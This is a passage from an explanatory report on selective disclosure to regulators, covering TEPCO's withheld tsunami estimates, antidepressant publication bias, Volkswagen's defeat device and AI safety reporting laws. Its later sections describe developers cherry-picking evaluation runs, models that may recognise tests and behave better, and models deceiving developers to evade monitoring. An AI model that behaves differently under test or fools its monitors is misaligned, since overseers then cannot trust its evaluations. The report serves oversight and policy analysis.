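TEPCO had to assess this after 2006, when NISA told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines that also covered tsunamis. It sought expert advice in February 2008 and was told to allow for a large earthquake off Fukushima. Nobody had a model of such an earthquake, so TEPCO used the model for Sanriku, moved it to the place that would be worst for the plant and calculated how high the water would reach. The calculated heights were 9.3 metres near reactor 2, 10.2 metres near reactor 5 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

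Prosecutors later said that a TEPCO subsidiary had made the 15.7-metre projection in March 2008, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). The government inquiry established only that TEPCO had the results by early June.

### The decision to commission a study

Around 10 June 2008, staff presented the figures to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who managed its nuclear facilities and was running Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami came. Muto asked for more detail on the calculation and on possible defences. At a second meeting around 31 July, staff told him that an offshore seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years.

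Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the Headquarters' forecast. TEPCO would build defences if the society's study showed they were needed. Until then, TEPCO would carry out NISA's recheck with the 2002 method, which gave a tsunami height of less than 6 metres. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, had heard about the plan by August and did not change it.

Muto and Yoshida told the inquiry that they had not believed such a tsunami would come. They said the Headquarters had not specified a place or size, and the calculation simply put an earthquake modelled on one from elsewhere in the worst possible spot. They were also busy trying to restart another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which an earthquake had shaken in 2007. They worried that a seawall might protect the reactors at the expense of neighbouring villages.

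TEPCO did carry out some real research. It consulted academics on the society's committee, who raised no particular objections to the plan. One of them gave TEPCO a draft paper on the huge Jogan tsunami of 869, which TEPCO used to calculate a tsunami height of 8.6 to 9.2 metres at the plant. TEPCO also paid for a survey of sand and mud that old tsunamis had left along the coast. The survey found Jogan deposits 10 kilometres north of the plant but none to the south.

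But the managers had decided in advance that the study was a precaution and that the high figure did not deserve consideration unless the society's work overturned the existing safety assessment. In December 2008, however, an outside expert told TEPCO that it could act on the Headquarters' forecast but would need positive evidence to ignore it.

The society expected to finish in October 2012, more than four years after Muto's decision. In August 2010 TEPCO staff set up a working group to consider what they might have to build. They looked at waterproofing the pump motors and putting a building around the pumps, but both ideas had technical problems. Nobody told the executive who had since taken over Muto's old job about the group.

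### When more study becomes a way to withhold

Muto had a reasonable case for more research in 2008, because the calculation depended on a disputed forecast and an expensive seawall in the wrong place could have done harm. An honest manager might have commissioned the same study.

TEPCO's delay became a form of withholding because the study determined which figure other people saw. The company kept using the low figure with NISA and kept the high one to itself, although experts could question the assumptions behind both. In August 2008, it could have given NISA the calculation behind the high figure, with a page explaining its weaknesses. That would have taken almost no effort and would not have committed TEPCO to building anything.

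This kind of withholding is hard to detect because nobody has to lie. A manager can truthfully say that the work is unfinished, and will usually find another question worth studying. An overseer could ask when the study will end, what result would change the decision and what the company will do in the meantime, but it would be most useful to demand the provisional figure.

The Japan Atomic Power Company had faced a milder version of the same problem at its Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami flood map, and the company used it to recalculate the expected tsunami height at the plant. The result was 5.72 metres, so the company decided to raise a protective wall from 4.91 to 6.11 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through gaps that builders had not yet sealed and stopped one of the three emergency generators,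 but the other two provided enough power to cool the reactor.

The comparison is a little unfair to TEPCO, which had also checked its plants against the 2007 maps and found nothing higher than it already expected. Adding just over a metre to a wall is also much easier than building a barrier in the sea. A seawall that took four years to build would not have been ready by March 2011 even if Muto had ordered it at the July meeting, so disclosure might not have saved the plant. But disclosure would have given NISA more than two and a half years to ask for quicker protective measures.

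### What NISA knew before March 2011

NISA first asked TEPCO in August 2009 how it was assessing tsunamis in light of the Jogan tsunami, which a member of one of NISA's expert panels had brought up. Yoshida agreed that staff should explain the plan for further study, but he told them not to give the calculated heights unless NISA explicitly asked for them.

At the meeting on 28 August, TEPCO's staff gave NISA the figure of 5 to 6 metres from the 2002 method. The statement was true, but it left out the company's other results of about 9 metres and 15.7 metres. This is one of the better documented examples of selective presentation, because Yoshida's instruction allowed the inquiry to establish that someone had chosen to omit the higher figures, which investigators usually have to infer.

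The NISA examiner asked for the Jogan result. On 7 September TEPCO told him and his section chief that the estimated tsunami height was roughly 8.6 to 8.9 metres. The examiner realised that water this high would submerge the pump motors and the reactors would lose their cooling. But the officials saw no urgency, so they did not require any construction or tell their superiors. TEPCO took their reaction as approval of its plan.

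In March 2010 a more senior NISA official, Yoshinori Moriyama, learned from his staff that a simple calculation put the Jogan tsunami above the level of the site, and that TEPCO would probably need a seawall. He didn't ask for the calculated height. He later told the inquiry that he had not been sensitive enough to the information he was getting.

NISA heard the 15.7-metre figure only because the Headquarters was about to revise its forecast. NISA expected the revision to raise questions about Fukushima, so it called TEPCO in on 7 March 2011. TEPCO's staff presented the full results and said they could not finish any defences by October 2012. They also mentioned that they had asked the education ministry, which was handling the revision, to make clear in the text that the source of the Jogan earthquake was still uncertain. The uncertainty was real, but TEPCO was trying to shape the conclusion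 by asking a public body to emphasise it.

The NISA officials replied that they might issue instructions after the revision came out. They again did not report to their superiors, and the earthquake struck four days later. The public learned of the meeting that August, when Moriyama described it at a press conference.

TEPCO was therefore not the only reason NISA failed to act. For eighteen months NISA had known of a lower estimate that was high enough to disable the cooling pumps, and had done little except encourage TEPCO to finish its report. It might have done no more with the 15.7-metre estimate, although water at that height would also have reached the ground around the reactor buildings, a danger that is harder to put off addressing.

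### TEPCO's defence

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a TEPCO spokesman described the 2008 work after the disaster as a voluntary trial analysis that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

The inquiry's final report gives this argument some support. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, which draws on investigators' interviews with seismologists, describes them as split over whether a large tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Many assumed that earthquakes repeat past patterns. In 2006 the government's disaster council left this type of earthquake out of its planning because there was no record of one there. Hardly anyone expected an earthquake as large as the one in 2011.

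The estimate was also less accurate than it looks. TEPCO had predicted 8.4 to 10.2 metres along the seafront, where the tsunami reached 13. The 15.7-metre figure applied to only one part of the site. It came close to the highest water of 2011 (15.5 metres) partly by luck, because TEPCO had modelled a different and much smaller earthquake.

But TEPCO had its own reasons to doubt the design height. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the company told an international conference in 2006 that there was about a 10 per cent chance of a tsunami exceeding it within 50 years, and a 1 per cent chance of one above 10 metres. Ten per cent over 50 years is roughly one chance in 500 each year. In a separate risk assessment, TEPCO put the chance of exceeding the design height at around one in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk was not high. With estimates that differed by a factor of about 20, TEPCO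 could reasonably have said that nobody knew the risk, but it had little reason to give the regulator only the most reassuring height.

### What the courts decided

In 2012 a parliamentary commission called the accident a "profoundly man-made disaster" that people could and should have foreseen, according to International Business Times' *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. Muto, Takekuro and TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, stood trial for professional negligence over the deaths of more than 40 people, mainly hospital patients, who died after the evacuation. But the Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. An appeal court agreed in January 2023.

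The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025. It held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reported. Katsumata had died by then. The case was the only criminal trial to arise from the accident, according to Arab News (2025).

A civil court had been much harsher in July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered former executives to pay TEPCO more than 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) quoted the judges as finding "considerable scientific reliability" in the Headquarters' forecast, and they thought similarly of the 15.7-metre estimate. They called Muto's decision to refer the estimate for study, without taking any measures, a "failure to take action". The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025.

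The final rulings favour the executives, but they concern whether the men could have foreseen the tsunami and had to prepare for it, not whether TEPCO should have shown NISA the calculation in 2008. Sincerely doubting that a flood will happen doesn't give a manager a good reason to keep the estimate from the people whose job is to check his judgement.

### The records TEPCO falsified

TEPCO's intent is much harder to dispute in the earlier scandal. Subrealism's *Culture of complicity* (2011), a reposted press report, identifies the man who exposed it as Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American nuclear inspector. He had worked for General Electric, a contractor that inspected TEPCO's reactors. In 2000 he told the Japanese government that TEPCO had falsified records of cracks in a steam dryer, a part that removes moisture from a reactor's steam. TEPCO had also tried to hide the repair by editing video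 of it, according to an article published by NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group.

The falsification went well beyond one dryer. NS Energy reported that the investigation covered 29 suspect cases, most involving cracks, at eight reactors in three plants. Some newspapers wrote that TEPCO had falsified all 29 reports, but Kuroda (2004), a TEPCO manager, wrote in the presentation *Lessons Learned from the TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal* that the company had examined 29 cases from 1986 to 2001 and found misconduct in 16.

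In September 2002 a newspaper revealed that TEPCO had also cheated on a leak test of the containment vessel at reactor 1 of Fukushima Daiichi. The vessel is supposed to hold in radioactive gas during an accident, and somebody had injected air during the test. The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002) reports that about ten employees of TEPCO and its contractor Hitachi admitted to manipulating the tests and submitting false reports. The two companies disagreed about who had given the order.

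This was fabrication, since the employees knew the results were false. The cracks may not have been very dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reported that NISA thought up to eight reactors might be running with cracks but saw no immediate threat. But an inspector who finds one false record can no longer rely on the others, and the 2002 investigations had not found everything. TEPCO later admitted to falsifying cooling-water data at Fukushima Daiichi in the 1980s. It had also faked a test at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

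### How the tip went back to TEPCO

The government first responded to Sugaoka by asking TEPCO to look into his claims, a request Kuroda dates to July 2000. NISA, which took over nuclear safety in January 2001, continued in much the same way. According to TEPCO's log of the correspondence, NISA suggested that the company ask GE about the dryer. TEPCO wrote to GE, which replied six weeks later that the man in charge at the time had left.

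This approach alerted TEPCO to what the government was looking for. NISA could not confirm the first allegation because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment, according to unnamed sources in Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*. The sources did not say whether TEPCO did this before or after it heard about the tip. Either way, NISA would have had a better chance of confirming the allegation if someone had gone to GE first for its copies of the records and videos.

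NISA kept in touch with Sugaoka, who told it about another case. In May 2002 GE told TEPCO that other inspection records might be false, and TEPCO began an internal investigation in June. NISA announced the affair on 29 August, just over two years after the first request to TEPCO. Takeo Hiranuma, the minister responsible, admitted that "two years is too long".

NISA said it had needed time to protect the informant and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The first excuse soon looked very weak, because the Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) cited sources who said the agency had given the informant's name to TEPCO in late 2000, in breach of government policy. NISA did not yet exist then, so if the date is right, the leak probably came from officials at the ministry that preceded it.

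Disclosing the informant's name gave TEPCO the chance to put pressure on him or on GE, which wanted to keep TEPCO as a customer. These reports contain no evidence that TEPCO did either. The disclosure also put evidence at risk, because a company that knows who its accuser is can work out which inspections he attended and which documents he could have seen. Legal protection can help an informant who loses his job, but it cannot restore records that the company has destroyed.

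Other insiders could also see from the leak how the government might treat them. Several TEPCO employees knew about the 15.7-metre estimate from 2008, and any of them could have taken it to NISA. They would have been reporting their employer to an agency that newspapers had accused six years earlier of giving TEPCO an informant's name.

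## Antidepressant trials and Volkswagen's diesel tests

NISA could not ask TEPCO for the 15.7-metre estimate until it knew the estimate existed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, is better placed to know what evidence exists. A company that wants to support an application with a clinical trial must register the trial before the results are in, so it can't later pretend that a disappointing one never took place. Doctors relied on medical journals, which made antidepressants look considerably better than the FDA's files did.

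A list of trials would not have helped regulators catch Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions with their own instruments while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

### What happened to 74 trials

The psychiatrist Erick Turner had worked as an FDA reviewer, so he knew what the agency's files contained. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

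The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug beat a placebo on the main measure chosen in advance. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently successful, but the success rate in the FDA's files was 51 per cent.

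In the 11 trials that changed from unfavourable to favourable, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the main measure. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result on another measure. A trial usually has several measures, so researchers who can choose among them afterwards have a good chance of finding one on which the drug did well.

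Turner and his co-authors also calculated how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They measured the benefit as an effect size, the average difference between patients on the drug and on the placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32 per cent higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers combined the trials, but the benefit was smaller than a doctor who relied on the journals would have believed.

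Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials to journals or editors had rejected them. The researchers also counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article covering several trials. Editors are less likely to be responsible for the 11 misleading articles, because authors normally decide which result to put first. The journals as a whole presented the evidence selectively, but the figures don't show who intended this.

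Antidepressants are an unusually well-measured example of reporting bias, which is common in medical research. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found similar distortions for about 50 treatments across 40 medical conditions.

### Why the list had to come first

The FDA's register listed the trials, so the researchers could find the 22 unfavourable ones that had not been published. Each trial had a protocol, which fixed the methods and the main measure before the results arrived, so the researchers could identify the 11 whose published reports departed from it. Companies also had to submit their raw data, which let the FDA's statisticians repeat the analysis.

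A company that lists its trials and writes its protocols after seeing the results can leave out the same trials that are missing from the journals and name whichever measure did best as the main one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later study that extended the comparison to 105 trials, pointed out that nobody could have identified the altered results without the FDA's reviews. It also found five negative trials whose articles reported the main result but concluded in the abstract, which might be all a busy doctor reads, that the treatment was effective.

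The measure chosen in advance isn't necessarily the best one. But researchers who may change it after seeing the data will get more false positives, even if they change it for reasons they sincerely believe. (Anthropic kept a similar freedom by setting no pass mark for its staff survey.)

The FDA had the unfavourable trials all along, so it was not misled. But for the eight older drugs, Turner's team needed paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Most doctors would never have gone to that trouble, so the complete list in the regulator's files was of little use to them.

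### Newer drugs and the gaps in registers

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, journals accurately reported all 15 positive ones and seven of the 15 unfavourable ones. The share of unfavourable trials reported accurately was therefore 47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs (8 per cent by the earlier paper's own count). The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it almost disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

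Individual drugs differed widely from the average. The two newest had no misreported trials. The FDA reviewed seven trials of vilazodone, but journals published only the two positive ones. The makers of desvenlafaxine combined two unfavourable trials in one favourable article, using a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out. Turner's team calculated that the combined result would not have been statistically significant with the original method.

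The rules on registering trials changed between the two groups of drugs. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a US law of 2007 made public registration compulsory for many trials. These changes probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants may have helped too. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the newer group had only 15 unfavourable trials.

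Registers still fail in fairly ordinary ways. Turner and colleagues reported that the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected under the 2007 law, and that journals continued to publish trials registered late or not at all. Late registration is almost useless for this purpose, because the researchers may already have seen the results. Even an entry made on time doesn't correct a misleading article unless somebody compares the two.

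Turner's team favoured a stronger remedy called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's question and method before the study begins and provisionally decides whether to publish it. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

### The lowest of ten runs

An AI developer can produce the same distortion with a single test, because a model's score usually varies from one run to the next. Suppose a model's scores have a true average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the developer has set a danger threshold at 45. The model is over the threshold, but if the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, it will probably appear to be under.

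If the runs are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected lowest of ten is about 1.54 standard deviations below the average:

50 − (1.54 × 5) = 42.3

The effect grows with the number of runs.

| Runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is below 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 47.2 | 29% |
| 5 | 44.2 | 58% |
| 10 | 42.3 | 82% |
| 20 | 40.7 | 97% |

The "42" a developer reports is a genuine score, and a reviewer who checks the log of that one run will find nothing wrong. The average of all ten runs would have been far more informative, and it would fall below 45 less than once in a thousand times.

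To notice the problem, a reviewer must know how many runs the developer made and what rule it used to choose among them. If the reviewer learns that 42 was the lowest of ten, they can add back the expected 7.7 points and estimate the true average at about 50. Knowing only one of the two facts isn't enough:

- If the reviewer knows that 42 was the lowest score but not how many runs there were, the estimate is about 45 for two runs and 51 for twenty. The model could be right at the threshold or well over it.
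- If the reviewer knows that there were ten runs but not how the developer chose the score, 42 could be the average, and the model would probably be safely below the threshold.

Reporting one score from several can be reasonable. An attacker can try repeatedly and use whatever works, so the highest of ten scores may reflect the danger better than the average. But somebody who wanted to exaggerate the model's abilities could also report only the highest score, which in this example is expected to be about 58. Deciding before the first run which score to report would make both tricks harder.

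Developers could also vary the instructions, the tools or the scoring method until they got a convenient result, much as the antidepressant articles switched measures. A register of planned tests would expose this only if it were complete, which may be harder to ensure for AI than for medicine. A drug trial involves dozens or hundreds of patients and many doctors, any of whom might remember it, but one engineer can test a model in an afternoon, see the result and then register a repeat as the first run. Automatic logs of every run would be harder to evade than a form that staff fill in.

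### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Even a perfect log doesn't help if the test gives the wrong result. Volkswagen admitted in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017) that it had designed its diesel cars to produce wrong results in emissions tests.

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides would soon apply. These gases contribute to smog and breathing problems. Supervisors realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough Americans would buy, so engineers working under them wrote software to cheat on the emissions tests.

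In the official emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and switched the car to a mode that met the emissions limits. In normal driving, the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (2015). Volkswagen later made the software check the steering wheel too, because nobody turns it during a test on rollers.

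Volkswagen added the steering-wheel check in response to breakdowns. Engineers suspected that some customers' cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. Volkswagen installed the updated software in existing cars during maintenance, and its employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

The laboratory readings were accurate for a car on rollers, but Volkswagen falsely certified to regulators that the cars met the standards. It also did not disclose the software, although manufacturers had to describe and justify any device that altered the emissions controls.

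In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that they could "absolutely not" use the software in its existing form. More engineers raised concerns that autumn, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, and both told them to destroy the document.

### Measuring emissions on the road

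The research that exposed the gap was meant to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were feasible, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in official tests. Cars built for the stricter American limits seemed a good example of cleaner diesels, so the ICCT paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three of them.

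Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments that analysed their exhaust as they moved. They drove five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, which Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, identify as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

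The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally met the limit, except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Its results on the other routes showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

The most revealing comparison was with laboratory results, which the team obtained partly by luck. "Serendipity played a major role," one of the researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019), wrote in a later presentation. The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but the search for suitable cars took them to southern California. There they could test both Volkswagens on the rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator. In the official test, the Jetta emitted half the permitted amount and the Passat little more than a third.

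The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. Neither Volkswagen showed a fault code. The researchers had used the Passat to check the portable instruments against CARB's laboratory equipment. Cold starts normally raise emissions, but the engines were already warm on the road.

Driving conditions were harder to dismiss as an explanation. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Hills and traffic clearly made a difference, so a manufacturer could plausibly blame them. The researchers also warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions.

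A gap between road and laboratory emissions did not by itself prove that anyone had broken the law. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars in Europe and the United States, covering 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's illegal software from legal loopholes that let manufacturers follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Road measurements can show that the official result is a poor guide to emissions in normal driving, but investigators need the software, documents or witnesses to find out why.

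### A year and a half of other explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. By late April the task force had briefed a supervisor on the fines Volkswagen could face if regulators discovered the software.

On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen employees met CARB and falsely blamed the high emissions on driving patterns, technical issues and other causes. That December the company notified regulators of a voluntary recall. CARB ran more of its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, which made the excuses harder to sustain. Regulators also threatened to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models.

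On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the deception at the next meeting with CARB. The next day, an employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers than on the road. On 3 September, Volkswagen formally admitted that it had installed a defeat device, the legal term for such software. The supervisor who made the admission gave the false impression that he had not previously known about the device. Regulators made the case public on 18 September.

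Volkswagen concealed the cause for about 17 months after its employees learned of the road tests. Outside measurements exposed the discrepancy, but the first real explanation came from someone inside the company.

The admission covered only the smaller, 2-litre engines. In March 2015 employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had assured CARB that their 3-litre engines did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the cars for sale the next day. On 2 November, two months after admitting the first deception, Volkswagen publicly denied installing forbidden software in the larger engines. Less than three weeks later, Audi admitted that those engines did contain forbidden software.

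Some employees had also destroyed documents when they realised that the company's lawyers were about to order staff to preserve them. Investigators for Volkswagen later recovered much of the material, and the company told the government about the destruction. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties and that estimates of the scandal's total cost to it were about $21 billion. The software was in roughly 585,000 cars in the United States and reportedly 11 million worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

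Carder and his co-authors noted that Volkswagen had already settled a US case over defeat devices in 1974, for $120,000. Four decades later, manufacturers still knew exactly which speeds a car would follow in the official test. After the 2015 scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Carder and his co-authors suggested going further by measuring emissions on the road and using surprise driving patterns in the laboratory.

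### Why one remedy cannot replace the other

A complete list of official tests would have made Volkswagen look honest, because its cars really did pass them. The regulator needed to measure emissions in a way that the software did not recognise as a test.

Independent measurement would have been a poor way to investigate the antidepressants. A researcher who repeated one of the published trials might have got another favourable result, because the drugs did have a modest effect. An unfavourable result would have been easy to blame on chance, and doctors would still have needed the list of trials to learn that 22 other unfavourable ones existed.

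An overseer of AI developers needs both records of every planned run and tests by outsiders. The records would show whether a score of 42 was the lowest of ten, but not whether the model behaves differently in an official test. To find that out, outsiders would have to test it in ways the developer had neither chosen nor seen in advance. METR has warned that models may recognise a test and behave better, which could happen without any engineer programming them to do so. A developer could then report every score honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests. Outsiders could make the same mistake if the model also recognised their tests.

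Independent measurement also requires access to what is being measured. The West Virginia researchers did not need access to Volkswagen's laboratories because they could drive cars that were already on American roads. Outsiders can test a public AI model in much the same way, but they need the developer's permission to test an internal one.

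## Laws on truthful reporting and protection for staff who speak

Volkswagen paid billions of dollars partly because American law already required carmakers to tell regulators the truth about emissions. No US state had a similar law about catastrophic risks from AI until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions, and the European Union can fine developers that give it incomplete information. All these laws depend on somebody noticing that a statement is misleading, and often only the developer's own staff know enough to do that.

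### What SB 53 prohibits

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

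The law limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The ban might therefore not cover a false statement about how much a model helps human hackers, because people approved the important steps even in the GTG-1002 campaign.

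The ban does not apply to a statement the developer made in good faith if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Sincere belief in a careless figure is therefore not enough. California does not have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false, although such knowledge would defeat a good-faith defence.

While revising the bill, legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

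A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. But a company that publishes a hundred pages, as Anthropic did in February, gives a prosecutor many more statements to challenge than one that publishes a short summary.

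### An omitted test in California

The invented developer described earlier promised extra safeguards if its model succeeded in 20 per cent of simulated break-ins. The model scored 8 per cent without hacking tools and 31 per cent with them. In its published risk report, the developer gives only the 8 per cent result, describes the test conditions accurately and concludes that the risk of an autonomous attack is low.

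The 8 per cent figure is true, so California would have to argue that the report as a whole is misleading. If managers had discussed the 31 per cent result and agreed to leave it out, they could hardly claim good faith. The case would be harder if the team that ran the second test had never told the report's author. The author would have acted in good faith, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish without asking for all the results. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts when employees in different parts of a company know different things.

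California might find it easier to rely on other parts of the law. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that promised safeguards at 20 per cent, measured 31 per cent and did nothing could be liable whatever the report's author believed. Large developers must also summarise the results of assessments they carried out under their frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can promise to act only on "representative" tests, which could let it disregard results it considers unrepresentative.

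None of this could happen unless California learned about the second test, and SB 53 gives officials no routine access to test logs. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the removed text for five years, but these duties don't cover a result that was never in the document. The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

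Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Smaller developers must also tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

### The summaries that only officials see

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries.

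Confidentiality protects real secrets, and officials may learn things that a company would never publish. But it also keeps the summaries from academics and rival engineers, who might notice a missing test. The ban on misleading statements appears to cover these summaries too, since it is not limited to public statements.

Charnock and colleagues noted that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models developers should disclose. They proposed questions such as how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to training systems a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. Specific questions would make selective presentation harder. A developer can omit the monitor test from a general summary unnoticed, but must answer a direct question about it or leave a visible gap.

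### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reported that the original version prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents they produced under the law. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's ban and good-faith exception almost word for word.

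Under the amendment, New York no longer has to prove that the developer knew it was misleading people, but the omitted test is no longer enough by itself. The state must show that leaving it out made the rest of the report misleading. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

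New York's new oversight office can consider requiring additional reports, a possible remedy that California's law lacks. It could ask developers to list every test they ran, similar to the FDA's list of drug trials.

Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It has the same ban and exception as the other two states' laws, and the same penalties as New York's. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor with access to unpublished material would have a better chance than a state official of finding the 31 per cent result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

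All three states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Most types count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe occurs. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. This counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met the conditions for that exception.

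### Incomplete answers in the European Union

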